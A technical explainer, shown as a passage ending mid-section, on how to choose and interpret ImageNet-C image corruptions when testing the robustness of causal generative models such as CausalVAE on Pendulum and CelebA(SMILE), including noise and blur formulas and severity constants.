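# Dataset perturbations for testing the distribution-shift robustness of causal generative models, and how to choose them

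## What the test does to a causal generative model

A causal generative model is a machine-learning model that produces images from a small set of hidden variables linked by cause and effect. A user can set one of these variables, such as the angle of a pendulum, and the model changes whatever depends on it, such as the position of the pendulum's shadow. Researchers often claim that these models are also robust to distribution shift, meaning a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Benhamza, Clausel and Tami (2025) tested this claim in *Counterfactual Robustness*. They degraded the input images of three such models with noise, blur, simulated weather and digital distortions such as compression, and measured how much the output images changed. They knew of no earlier study that had done this for causal generative models.

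### Encoders, decoders and hidden variables

Each model has an encoder and a decoder, both neural networks. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, the latent variables, and the decoder (also called a generator) turns such a list back into an image. Training adjusts both networks until the decoded images resemble the originals. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the design behind two of the three models, the encoder outputs a probability distribution over the latent variables instead of a single list, and a penalty during training keeps that distribution close to a preset one, the prior. Under the usual prior, the latent variables are independent of one another.

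The factors that determine an image are often not independent. *CausalVAE* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces Pendulum, a synthetic dataset whose factors are clearly dependent. Each of its roughly 7,000 images, 96 pixels square, shows a pendulum, a light source and a shadow. A program draws the pendulum and light angles independently, each between about −45 and 45 degrees, then computes the shadow by trigonometry. The dataset has four causal variables and four arrows, with pendulum angle and light position each causing both shadow position and shadow length. Each image is labeled with the true values of all four variables.

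*Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proved that when the true factors cause one another, training a model with an independent prior favours a solution that mixes the factors over one that keeps each in its own latent variable. This happens even when the model can learn from labels, unless the labels are given more weight than a certain threshold, which Shen, Liu and colleagues consider impossible to estimate in practice. They instead build the causal structure into the model, as Yang and colleagues do.

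### Structural causal models and interventions

That structure takes the form of a structural causal model (SCM). In the definition that Komanduri, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Diffusion Autoencoders*, use, an SCM gives every variable $z_i$ an equation

$$z_i = f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i, u_i)$$

where $\mathrm{pa}_i$ stands for the variable's direct causes (its parents in the graph) and $u_i$ is a noise term, independent of all the other noise terms. The noise covers whatever the parents leave open. For Pendulum the equations are:

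$$\text{angle} = u_1, \qquad \text{light} = u_2$$

$$\text{position} = f_3(\text{angle}, \text{light}, u_3), \qquad \text{length} = f_4(\text{angle}, \text{light}, u_4)$$

An intervention, written do(z = c), replaces one of these equations with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. In the graph, this removes every arrow into z. Under do(angle = 0), the pendulum's angle is 0 in every image, and the shadow follows from the new angle and the original light. Under do(length = 0), only the shadow's length changes, because no arrow runs from the shadow back to the pendulum or the light. An intervention can produce a physically impossible scene, and Yang and colleagues give the example of an image with a pendulum and a light but no shadow.

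Intervening on a variable differs from conditioning on it, which means selecting the cases where it happens to have a given value. Images with short shadows have particular combinations of pendulum angle and light position, so selecting them also selects for those causes. Komanduri and colleagues saw this difference when they changed the light position in a diffusion model conditioned on labels, with no causal graph, and the pendulum moved as well.

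A counterfactual is an intervention applied to one particular image. It shows what that image would have looked like if, for example, the angle had been 0. Komanduri and colleagues compute it in three steps. They encode the image into its noise terms. Then they compute the variables in order from causes to effects, setting the intervened variable to the constant and using the ordinary equations for the others. Finally, they decode the result. Benhamza and colleagues call a trained model with one intervention held fixed a counterfactual model, written $G_{z_j=c}$. It takes any image and returns that image's counterfactual. Pendulum has four variables, so each trained model gives four counterfactual models for each value of $c$.

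Their second dataset, CelebA(SMILE), is drawn from CelebA, which holds about 200,000 photographs of faces labelled with many attributes. CelebA(SMILE) keeps four of these attributes (gender, smile, eyes open and mouth open). In the graph that Benhamza and colleagues use, gender and smile have no parents. Each points to both eyes open and mouth open, and a fifth arrow runs from mouth open to eyes open. When Yang and colleagues intervened on smile in their own model, the mouth changed too, but intervening on the mouth did not change the smile. The CelebA(SMILE) graph is a human judgement about faces, whereas the Pendulum graph is true by construction because a program generated the images from it.

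### How the three models contain an SCM

One formula covers all three models in the 2025 study:

$$z = f\big((I - A^\top)^{-1}\, h(u)\big)$$

Here $u$ is the list of noise terms and $A$ is a table of arrow strengths, with a zero wherever the graph has no arrow. The inverse matrix adds up the influence of each noise term along every chain of arrows. The functions $f$ and $h$ act on each variable separately.

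**CausalVAE** leaves out $f$ and $h$, so its SCM is linear. The encoder produces the noise terms, a causal layer turns them into causal variables, and a "mask layer" recomputes each variable from its parents before the decoder generates the image. To intervene, Yang and colleagues fix the chosen variable both before and after the mask layer, which passes the change on to the variable's children.

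**SCM-VAE**, a 2022 successor, keeps the encoder's output as the noise but replaces the linear SCM with what its designers call a post-nonlinear additive noise model. In an additive noise model, each variable is a function of its parents plus an independent noise term, as *FlexCausal* (2026) defines it for a newer VAE of the same family. "Post-nonlinear" means a learned nonlinear function $f$ then acts on the result.

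**DEAR**, the model of Shen and colleagues, uses the SCM as the prior, with both $f$ and $h$ nonlinear. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a survey, points out that DEAR's encoder maps an image directly to the causal variables, without the intermediate noise encodings of CausalVAE. In adversarial training, a third network learns to tell real images paired with their encodings from generated images paired with the latent variables behind them, while the encoder, generator and SCM adjust until the two kinds of pair look alike. DEAR needs labels for some of the images and a graph that contains at least all the true arrows.

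### The test, step by step

Benhamza and colleagues illustrate their procedure with CausalVAE on Pendulum:

1. Fix an intervention, here do(angle = 0), which turns the trained model into a counterfactual model.
2. Choose a perturbation and apply it to the images, which gives a perturbed copy of the dataset.
3. Pass the clean images and the perturbed images through the same counterfactual model.
4. Compute how similar the two sets of output images are.

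In symbols, with $X$ for the clean dataset and $X^*$ for the perturbed one, they call the model counterfactually γ-robust to the perturbation if

$$\mathrm{SIM}\big(G_{z_j=c}(X^*),\; G_{z_j=c}(X)\big) \ge \gamma$$

where SIM is any measure of similarity between two sets of images. In the experiments they use the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is a distance, so a low value counts as robust. They set the chosen variable to 0 for Pendulum and to 0.8 for CelebA(SMILE), where they consider 0 meaningless.

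Benhamza and colleagues trained each of the three models once per dataset, using only clean images and the default settings from the original papers. They introduced the perturbed images after training, so the test measures how well a finished model handles damage that its training did not include, not how well it could learn to handle that damage.

The score compares the model's outputs for clean and perturbed images. It doesn't use the original photograph or the correct counterfactual, so a good score doesn't show that the counterfactuals are accurate. A model that drew the same pendulum for every image would score perfectly, and one that got the shadow wrong in the same way on both clean and perturbed images would also score well. Komanduri and colleagues measure accuracy separately. They train networks to estimate each causal variable from an image, and report how far the estimate for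 the counterfactual is from the true value.

Suppose a linear SCM sets shadow length to half the angle plus half the light position plus noise, and grain in the image makes the encoder overestimate the angle by 0.2. Without an intervention, the decoder receives an angle that is off by 0.2 and a shadow length that is off by 0.1. Under do(angle = 0), both errors disappear because the constant replaces the faulty angle before it is used to compute the length. Under do(length = 0), the length is unaffected by the error, but the angle is still off by 0.2. The same damaged image can therefore cause errors in one counterfactual model but not in another, and Benhamza and colleagues found that robustness varies with the intervention.

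All of this assumes that the latent variables come from the input image. In CausalVAE and SCM-VAE they do, because the encoder's output supplies the noise terms. This is less clear for DEAR, because Shen and colleagues allow the latent variables to come from either an encoded image or a random draw from the prior, and in either case the noise can stay fixed or be redrawn. If the latent variables are drawn from the prior, the image has no influence on the output, so perturbing it has no effect. Benhamza and colleagues describe DEAR's counterfactuals as generated from "latent factors sampled from the interventional SCM", which doesn't make clear how much of the image's encoding they kept. This ambiguity matters when comparing DEAR's score with the other two.

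### Where the perturbations come from

The perturbations come from ImageNet-C, a benchmark for image classifiers introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It consists of damaged copies of the validation images from ImageNet, a large object-recognition dataset. Each kind of damage, called a corruption, is a fixed procedure that doesn't depend on the model being tested, though some include a random element such as the shape of a fog cloud. The fifteen types of corruption fall into four categories, and each type has five severity levels, which makes 75 corruptions in all.

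| Category | Main types | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | speckle noise |
| Blur | defocus blur, frosted glass blur, motion blur, zoom blur | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturate |

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the fifteen main corruption types, because a network trained on them would look more robust than it is. Researchers still need something to check a model against while they adjust it, so the benchmark provides one extra type per category.

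The main ImageNet-C score counts how often a classifier fails to give the correct label $y$ for a corrupted image $c(x)$. For a companion dataset of subtler changes, Hendrycks and Dietterich instead measure whether the classifier gives the same answer before and after the change, even if that answer is wrong. The test of causal generative models takes its corruptions from ImageNet-C, but it is closer to this second measure because it compares outputs with other outputs.

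Benhamza and colleagues attribute sixteen perturbations to ImageNet-C, one more than the main benchmark has. The sixteenth is speckle noise, which comes from the benchmark's extra set and gives the noise category four types, like the others. They write that the sixteen belong to "five main categories" but list only four. Four is correct, because noise, blur, weather and digital cover every type in the study.

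Sixteen perturbation types at five severities give eighty perturbed versions of each dataset. With three models, two datasets and four interventions per dataset, a full run at one intervention value requires 1,920 comparisons between a clean and a perturbed set of outputs.

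## Stating what change in the world each perturbation stands for

The robustness test counts any difference between a model's outputs on clean and perturbed images as an error. This is fair only when the perturbation changes something the output should not depend on. Grain from a cheap camera sensor is such a change, because it doesn't affect the angle of the pendulum. But if a perturbation moves the shadow, the output should change too, and the test would wrongly penalize a model that reproduces the moved shadow. So before running the test, a researcher has to decide which cause of the image each perturbation alters.

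### Valid perturbations

*A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020) divides the causes of an image X into three groups. Y is the target that a classifier has to predict. M contains the causes that someone can manipulate artificially. Z contains the remaining causes, which nobody can manipulate in the application at hand (this Z is unrelated to the latent variables written z above). For a handwritten digit, Y is the digit itself, Z includes the writer's style, and M includes rotation and sideways shifts.

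A valid perturbation is an intervention on M alone. If F stands for the process that produces the image, the clean and perturbed images are

$$x = F(y, z, m), \qquad x^* = F(y, z, m^*)$$

Zhang and colleagues exclude changes to Y because they change the correct answer. If someone redraws a 3 as an 8, a classifier that outputs 8 is right. They also exclude changes to Z because, by definition, Z cannot be manipulated. F stays the same too because causal systems are modular, which means that changing one cause does not change how the other causes affect the image.

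In the training data, M may depend on Y. For instance, people might smile more often in well-lit photographs. An intervention removes that dependence, because whoever sets the lighting sets it without regard to the smile. Zhang and colleagues therefore include no link between Y and M in deep CAMA, the classifier they build on this definition.

ImageNet-C corruptions do not go back to the causes. Each one is a function $c$ that takes a finished image and returns a damaged one. It therefore fits the definition only if some value $m^*$ exists for which

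$$c\big(F(y, z, m)\big) = F(y, z, m^*)$$

In words, editing the finished picture must give the same picture that the altered cause would have produced. Zhang and colleagues don't write this condition down, but it follows from their definition. JPEG compression comes very close to meeting it, because saving the file is already the last step in making a picture. Fog meets it roughly at best, since real fog thickens with distance and a flat image doesn't record distances. It is hard to name any $m^*$ for elastic transformation, which bends the picture as if it were printed on rubber.

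Researchers disagree about which variable an adversarial perturbation intervenes on. Zhang and colleagues count adversarial perturbations as interventions on M, chosen to deceive the classifier. Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, treat digital ones as interventions on the image X itself. The second reading seems more natural for a pattern of pixel changes that no camera or weather would produce.

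### Several variables instead of one target

Zhang and colleagues' definition needs adapting here because it is built around a single target, as in a classifier, whereas a causal generative model for Pendulum represents four variables. Their extension to data with several observed variables still has one target. It allows manipulation of the target's effects, and of the other causes of those effects, as long as the target and its influence on the effects stay intact.

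Suppose the target is the pendulum angle. The angle and the light both affect the shadow. Moving the light is a valid perturbation because it doesn't change the angle, so a good predictor should still predict the same angle. The same change is not valid for a model such as CausalVAE, because light position is one of the variables it represents and a correct output shows the light in its new position.

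For a causal generative model, then, every represented variable has to keep its value:

$$x = F(\text{angle}, \text{light}, \text{position}, \text{length}, m)$$

$$x^* = F(\text{angle}, \text{light}, \text{position}, \text{length}, m^*)$$

The equations that link the variables must also stay the same. This is the causal form of semantic preservation, the requirement that a perturbation leave an image's labels or causal variables unchanged.

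The requirement is stricter for continuous variables than for binary ones. Pendulum's variables are continuous, so moving the shadow by a few pixels already makes its label wrong. *Shadow Datasets, New challenging datasets for Causal Representation Learning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) notes that CelebA(SMILE)'s variables are all binary, and an open mouth that is slightly bent is still open. The same elastic transformation can therefore preserve the face labels while making the pendulum labels wrong.

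Zhu and colleagues also compare the datasets by their nuisance factors, the causes of an image's appearance that the model is not asked to represent. CelebA has 36 besides its four causal variables, while Pendulum has none. Pendulum's generator therefore has no M to intervene on, so any corruption adds a new cause. Zhu and colleagues built two shadow datasets as harder successors to Pendulum, and these do have a nuisance factor, the object's colour, which takes seven values and has no causal link to the other factors. Turning a red cube blue in those datasets is a valid perturbation without reinterpretation, because the rendering program can produce a blue cube.

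For Pendulum, we have to imagine that a camera photographed every training image perfectly. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues train only on clean data, they keep M in the model and fix it at a null value, m = 0. On that reading, a corruption sets m to a nonzero value for the first time.

The graph for CelebA(SMILE) may be wrong. It gives gender and smile no common cause and no arrow between them, so the two should be statistically independent. Zhu and colleagues ran a chi-squared test and found that they are not (p = 3 × 10⁻⁵). They advise against using the dataset at all, mainly because they consider it ethically troubling to assume that gender causes open eyes. A perturbation can still leave all four labels unchanged, but nobody can check it against the true equations, as they can for Pendulum.

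### Rare image, intervention or distribution shift

Even a perturbation that changes no labels can stand for different changes in the world. In their review, Drenkow and colleagues describe how an image is made as a structural causal model. A scene contains the objects of interest and an environment, which includes weather, lighting and distracting objects. A sensor records the scene, and a rendering step, such as compression, turns the recording into the final image.

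A system that classifies street signs in a region where it rarely snows illustrates the possible readings. A photograph of a snow-covered sign there is a rare sample from the tail of the unchanged distribution, where the probability of the weather condition falls below some small threshold δ.

Waiting for photographs of every type of sign under snow would take a long time, so a researcher who wants to see them can make snow common in the test set instead. Drenkow and colleagues describe this as a soft intervention, which replaces the usual distribution of one variable with a chosen one and doesn't have to fix the variable at a single value. The weather in the region stays the same. If the system moves to another country, however, the signs, languages and landscape all change. Drenkow and colleagues reserve the term distribution shift for true changes of this kind.

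Drenkow and colleagues combine the first two readings in their account of corruption testing, in which the researcher intervenes to study conditions that are rare but real. They therefore assume that these conditions have nonzero probability. If the data-generating process never produces corrupted images, they say, a test set of corrupted images is a distribution shift.

Pendulum falls under that exception. Its program draws no snow, grain or compression artefacts, so none of the sixteen corruptions can count as a rare sample. Each is a distribution shift relative to the training data, even if one also describes it as an intervention on an imaginary camera. CelebA consists of photographs, which presumably already vary in sharpness, exposure and compression. A moderately blurred face may be a rare or even an ordinary image, whereas a face behind the heaviest simulated snow is probably unlike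 anything in the dataset. Unlike a score on Pendulum, a score on CelebA(SMILE) can therefore reflect how a model handles unusual members of its own training distribution. This is one reason not to read a difference in scores between the two datasets as a general difference between drawings and photographs.

Researchers rarely work out which reading applies. Drenkow and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of robustness to natural image changes and found that researchers matched their corruptions only loosely, if at all, to conditions in the tail of the data. Researchers also favored sensor effects such as noise, which were the focus of 25 studies, compared with nine for the environment and seven for rendering.

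Benhamza, Clausel and Tami, who created the 2025 test, qualify it in a 2026 workshop paper, *Towards Understanding When Causal Structure Improves Robustness*. The paper compares causal generative models with ordinary ones under sixteen perturbations at five severities. The researchers write that a shift approximates an intervention when it changes particular generative factors and leaves the underlying mechanisms unchanged. They think only some shifts fit this description, and they do not specify which of the sixteen do. They also warn that a causal model, though well suited to reasoning about interventions, may not have an advantage on every shift in the test. If a corruption corresponds to no intervention in the model's graph, there is little reason to expect the graph to help.

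A corruption can also represent less of a real change than its name suggests. Drenkow, Paul and colleagues object in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* that the usual benchmarks test isolated effects and ignore the causes that produce them together. Their example is a photograph taken in poor light, which can show three distortions at once because of how the photographer compensates. Opening the aperture leaves less of the scene in focus, lengthening the exposure blurs anything that moves, and raising the ISO setting adds noise.

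An intervention on the light itself would change focus, blur and noise together. Adding Gaussian noise alone represents a narrower change, such as a worse sensor under the same light and settings. This is worth testing, but passing does not show that a model works in the dark. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) start from the cause. They change the scanner type behind a medical image while largely preserving the patient's anatomy, instead of adjusting brightness or contrast.

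### Sorting the sixteen corruptions for Pendulum

Benhamza and colleagues group their corruptions by appearance, as ImageNet-C does. The table below instead sorts them by cause, which is this report's own analysis rather than a published result. It starts from the 2021 review's division into environment, sensor and rendering, and adds a row for corruptions that may alter one of Pendulum's four labelled variables.

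| What the corruption changes | Corruptions | What happens to the labels |
|---|---|---|
| The camera | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise, speckle noise, defocus blur, motion blur, zoom blur | They stay true, though strong blur makes the ends of the shadow hard to locate |
| The file | pixelation, JPEG compression | They stay true, though coarse pixels limit how precisely anyone can read them |
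| The scene | snow, frost, frosted glass blur, brightness | They stay true unless something covers the pendulum, the light or the shadow |
| Possibly a labelled variable | elastic transformation, contrast, fog | Elastic transformation can make them false; contrast and fog can make the shadow unreadable |

Some placements are debatable. Motion blur smears the whole picture, as a shaking camera would, whereas the pendulum's swing would smear only the pendulum and its shadow. Frost and frosted glass are listed under the scene because they sit between the camera and the pendulum and are not properties of the camera. Brightness could mean stronger daylight or a longer exposure. ImageNet-C classes it as weather, and either way the shadow's geometry stays the same.

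The last row contains two problems. Elastic transformation moves parts of the image relative to one another. It can shift or stretch the shadow or bend the pendulum's rod, so that the stored labels no longer describe the picture. Some of the new pictures also don't fit the trigonometric equations that relate the shadow to the pendulum and the light, which violates the requirement that the equations stay the same.

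Contrast and fog do not move the shadow, but as severity increases they bring its shade closer to the background's until the shadow can no longer be seen. In the 2021 review, contrast is a sensor effect and fog is an environmental effect, and at mild severities each belongs with the other corruptions in its group. At high severities, the label may still be correct for the original scene, but nobody could determine it from the image.

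An image that shows a pendulum and a light but no shadow is also ambiguous. An encoder can't tell from the area where the shadow would be alone whether fog has hidden the shadow or an intervention has removed it, as in the example from Yang and colleagues. The output should have no shadow if an intervention removed it, but should include one if fog hid it, and the model could in principle reconstruct that shadow from the pendulum's angle and the light.

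In 2025, Benhamza and colleagues reported that, averaged over the models, contrast did the most damage on Pendulum and JPEG compression the least. They present this as a difference in how strongly the perturbations affect the counterfactual models. JPEG compression is one of the clearest cases of a label-preserving change, so its low score is easy to interpret. The high score for contrast has at least two possible explanations, which FID alone can't distinguish: the models may be oversensitive to a harmless change of exposure, or the shadow may have vanished from their input.

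### Why the labels have to survive

The theory in the 2026 paper makes the dependence on labels explicit. CausalVAE's encoder receives an image's labels along with the image. Benhamza and colleagues add a perturbation δ to the image $x$ and prove a lower bound on the probability that the two outputs lie within a distance $r$ of each other. Throughout the proof they keep the same labels for the clean and the perturbed image. With $\ell$ for the labels and $\mu$ for the average noise terms that the encoder produces, one step relies on

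$$\lVert \mu(x+\delta, \ell) - \mu(x, \ell) \rVert \le b\,\lVert \delta \rVert$$

The constant $b$ limits how fast the encoder's output can change with the image, but not how much it can change with the labels. If the perturbation changes the true labels to $\ell^*$ and the researcher updates them, the left side becomes the distance between $\mu(x+\delta, \ell^*)$ and $\mu(x, \ell)$, and the bound no longer applies.

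Keeping the old labels preserves the inequality but undermines its interpretation. For example, the encoder might receive a picture of a short shadow with a label for a long one. The model then scores well if its output follows the label and ignores the picture, and badly if its output correctly reflects the picture.

The problem also arises when the encoder isn't given labels. In the simple linear SCM, shadow length is half the angle plus half the light position plus noise. With the angle at 0.4, the light at 0.2 and no noise, the length is 0.3. If an elastic transformation shortens the shadow to 0.2 but happens not to change the pendulum or the light, a perfect encoder reads all three values correctly and attributes the missing 0.1 to noise.

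| Intervention | Shadow length, clean input | Shadow length, perturbed input |
|---|---|---|
| do(angle = 0) | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| do(length = 0) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The outputs differ under do(angle = 0) even though the model has made no mistake. The difference disappears under do(length = 0), because the constant overwrites the altered variable. So a corruption that changes labels can make one intervention look more robust than another even in a perfect model. The 2025 study compares interventions in this way, and its main charts average the scores over all the perturbations. Its finding about noise perturbations is less open to this objection, because noise leaves the labels correct.

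Researchers can fix this by recording, for each perturbation, which cause it changes and to what value, which variables stay fixed, and whether the training data contained such cases. For JPEG compression on Pendulum, the entry could read: "file saved at lower quality; angle, light, shadow position and shadow length unchanged; no compressed images in training." The entry for heavy fog would also need a note that the shadow may be invisible, and the researcher could then report fog separately or stop at a lower severity. This is easy to check on Pendulum because the program that draws each image computes the shadow's exact location, so a researcher can measure whether the pixels there still differ from the background after the corruption.

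## How noise and blur are applied

Eight of the sixteen corruptions are noises or blurs. Noise here means random grain in the pixels, not the noise terms of an SCM. Noise changes each pixel independently of its neighbours, whereas blur replaces each pixel with a mixture of the pixels around it.

The main text of the 2025 study by Benhamza and colleagues lists the corruptions but not the constants that set their severity levels. The constants below come from the source code of YAMLE, a machine-learning library that adapts the original ImageNet-C functions. They suit ImageNet photographs, so smaller images may need different ones. PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, a Python package of the same functions, is designed for images 224 pixels square.

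| Corruption | What severity controls | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Shot noise | expected photons at full brightness | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Impulse noise | share of values replaced | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Speckle noise | standard deviation, as a share of the pixel's value | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
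| Defocus blur | disk radius in pixels | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Frosted glass blur | smoothing width in pixels | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Frosted glass blur | largest swap distance in pixels | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Frosted glass blur | number of passes | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Motion blur | line length / spread of weights, in pixels | 21 / 3 | 31 / 5 | 31 / 8 | 31 / 12 | 41 / 15 |
| Zoom blur | largest enlargement, approximately | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |

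An image file stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Most of the functions first divide these by 255, so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, and multiply the result by 255 at the end.

### Gaussian noise and clipping

Gaussian noise imitates the grain that appears in low light. For each colour value $x$, the code draws a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and adds it:

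$$x' = \mathrm{clip}(x + \varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

Severity sets the standard deviation σ, which is the same in dark and bright areas. Every colour channel of every pixel gets an independent draw, so the grain is coloured. The noise hides fine detail, such as the exact end of a thin shadow, but larger shapes survive because independent errors mostly cancel when averaged. At severity 5, a single value is typically off by 0.38 before clipping, while the average over a 5 by 5 pixel patch is off by about 0.08.

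Clipping sets any sum below 0 to 0 and any sum above 1 to 1. This introduces a bias, because a pixel at 0.1 can fall by at most 0.1 but can rise by as much as 0.9. At severity 5, about 40% of draws would take that pixel below 0, and clipping raises its average to 0.21. A pixel at 0.9 drops to an average of 0.79 for the same reason. Mid-grey pixels have no such bias because clipping cuts off equal amounts on both sides.

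Averaging over a patch removes the random part of the error but not this bias. On average, black becomes 0.15 and white becomes 0.85, so strong Gaussian noise also lowers contrast. Even an encoder that smoothed away the grain perfectly would still be left with a paler shadow than in the clean image.

### Shot noise

Light arrives as separate photons, and the number that reach a pixel during an exposure varies by chance even when the scene doesn't change. The code imitates this with a Poisson distribution, which describes random counts and has a variance equal to its mean:

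$$x' = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{N}{c}\right), \qquad N \sim \mathrm{Poisson}(c\,x)$$

The constant $c$ is the expected number of photons at full brightness. It is smaller at higher severities, because fewer photons give a less reliable count. Without scaling by $c$, a pixel value between 0 and 1 would usually give a count of 0 or 1. The documentation for ImageJ's *Add Poisson Noise* includes a warning against using pixel values that small. The *PoissonNoise* function in the image-analysis library DIPlib has a similar factor, which relates pixel values to the number of photons a camera records.

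Before clipping, the standard deviation of the result is $\sqrt{x/c}$. Bright pixels therefore vary more than dark ones, although less relative to their own brightness. A black pixel stays black because its expected count is zero. Counts can't be negative, so clipping acts only at the top of the range and lowers the average of bright areas. At severity 5, white averages 0.78, and every colour value becomes 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 because clipping reduces any count above 3 to full brightness. This removes gentle changes in shade.

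The main physical simplification in the ImageNet-C code is that it draws its Poisson counts from the stored pixel values. These values aren't proportional to light intensity, because image files use a curve that gives dark tones more of the range. Albumentations, another image library, undoes this curve by raising each value to the power 2.2, draws the counts, and then applies the curve again.

A stored value of 0.5 is five times a stored value of 0.1 but represents about 34 times as much light. In the ImageNet-C version, a pixel stored as 0.5 has 2.2 times the noise of a pixel stored as 0.1. With the conversion, mild shot noise is only about 17% stronger in the darker pixel. So this corruption's characteristic pattern of more grain in brighter areas comes largely from skipping the conversion.

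### Impulse and speckle noise

Impulse noise imitates the bit errors that can occur when a device stores or sends an image. The code picks a random share of the colour values and replaces each with 0 or 1, with equal probability. Because it picks red, green and blue values separately, the damaged pixels usually take on false colours. At severity 5 it replaces 27% of the values, so 61% of pixels have at least one colour value selected for replacement.

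The remaining values are unchanged, whereas the other three noises alter nearly every value that isn't black. Clipping has no effect here, but the average still moves towards mid-grey. At severity 5, a value of 0.1 averages 0.21, the same as under Gaussian noise. Real bit errors are more varied than this noise, which only sets values to the extremes of the range. Flipping the last of a value's eight bits changes it by 1/255, too little to notice, while flipping the first changes it by about half the range.

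Impulse noise and shot noise can have very different effects on classifiers of handwritten digits. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, applied both to MNIST, a dataset of bright digits on a black background. One classifier, trained to resist adversarial perturbations, was correct on 98% of the images with shot noise but only 57% of those with impulse noise. Earlier research had found that such training teaches a network to treat every pixel as either above or below about 0.5. Impulse noise turns some of the black background pixels white, which moves them across that threshold, whereas shot noise can't brighten black pixels. This difference probably explains most of the gap in accuracy.

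Speckle noise multiplies the random draw by the pixel's own value before adding it:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}(x + x\,\varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich define speckle noise only by this dependence on brightness and don't name a physical cause. The name comes from radar, ultrasound and laser imaging, where waves reflected from a rough surface interfere with one another. In an ordinary photograph, it is harder to say what speckle noise represents than what the other three represent. Speckle noise leaves black areas untouched and disturbs bright ones most, so a black shadow on a light background keeps its shade while the background around it becomes grainy.

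### A dark pixel and a grey pixel

If the random draw at severity 5 is one standard deviation above zero, Gaussian noise adds 0.38 to a colour value, while speckle noise adds 60% of the value itself. A colour value of 0.10 in a dark pixel then becomes 0.48 with Gaussian noise and 0.16 with speckle noise. A value of 0.50 in a mid-grey pixel becomes 0.88 with Gaussian noise and 0.80 with speckle noise.

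For shot noise at severity 5, the expected counts are 0.3 photons for the dark pixel and 1.5 for the grey one. The dark pixel has a 74% chance of receiving no photons and turning black. If each pixel receives one photon, both become 0.33 and the difference in brightness between them disappears.

The table gives the standard deviation before clipping and the average afterwards.

| Noise | Severity | Standard deviation, dark | Standard deviation, grey | Average, dark | Average, grey |
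|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Gaussian | 5 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Shot | 1 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Shot | 5 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Speckle | 1 | 0.015 | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Speckle | 5 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Whether shot noise or Gaussian noise is stronger depends on how bright the image is. At severities 1 and 5, shot noise varies more than Gaussian noise in pixels brighter than about 0.4, and less in darker ones. The two can therefore do different amounts of damage at the same severity level, and the stronger one can differ between a dark photograph and a drawing on a white background.

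All four functions treat every pixel independently, but in real photographs the noise in neighbouring pixels is often correlated. Most cameras record only one colour at each pixel and fill in the other two from neighbouring pixels, so an error in one pixel spreads to those around it. Correlated noise is harder to remove by averaging. If all the pixels in each 2 by 2 block shared the same error, the average over a larger patch would be about twice as uncertain as with independent errors. A model that copes with independent noise may therefore do worse on real photographs. Albumentations offers a separate film-grain effect that adds correlated noise.

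Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the images in their published dataset as lightly compressed JPEG files, so the images with Gaussian noise also have slight compression damage. A researcher who applies the function to Pendulum and saves the result without compression gets only the noise.

### Blur as a weighted average

Defocus and motion blur both replace each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, an operation called convolution:

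$$x'_{i,j} = \sum_{a,b} k_{a,b}\; x_{i+a,\,j+b}, \qquad \sum_{a,b} k_{a,b} = 1$$

The table of weights $k$ is called the kernel, and the function applies the same kernel everywhere in the image. An average of values between 0 and 1 also lies between 0 and 1, so clipping has almost no effect on a blurred image.

The strip below shows how blur affects a thin shadow. The background is 0.9, and the shadow is two pixels wide with a value of 0.3. The second row replaces each pixel with the plain average of itself and its two neighbours, and the third row uses five pixels instead of three.

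| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average of 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average of 5 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.9 |

The total darkness stays the same but spreads over more pixels. In the last row, the shadow is six pixels wide and at most 0.24 darker than the background, compared with 0.6 in the original. Its edges are now hard to locate, but its middle hasn't moved. This suggests that in Pendulum, a symmetric blur should obscure the shadow's length before its position. Blur concentrates its changes at edges and leaves flat areas unchanged, whereas Gaussian noise affects the whole image.

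### Defocus and motion blur

An out-of-focus lens spreads each point of light into a small disk. The defocus kernel reproduces this by giving equal weight to every pixel inside a disk, apart from slight smoothing at the rim. The disk covers 29 pixels at severity 1 and 317 at severity 5. Details much narrower than the disk fade into their surroundings in every direction.

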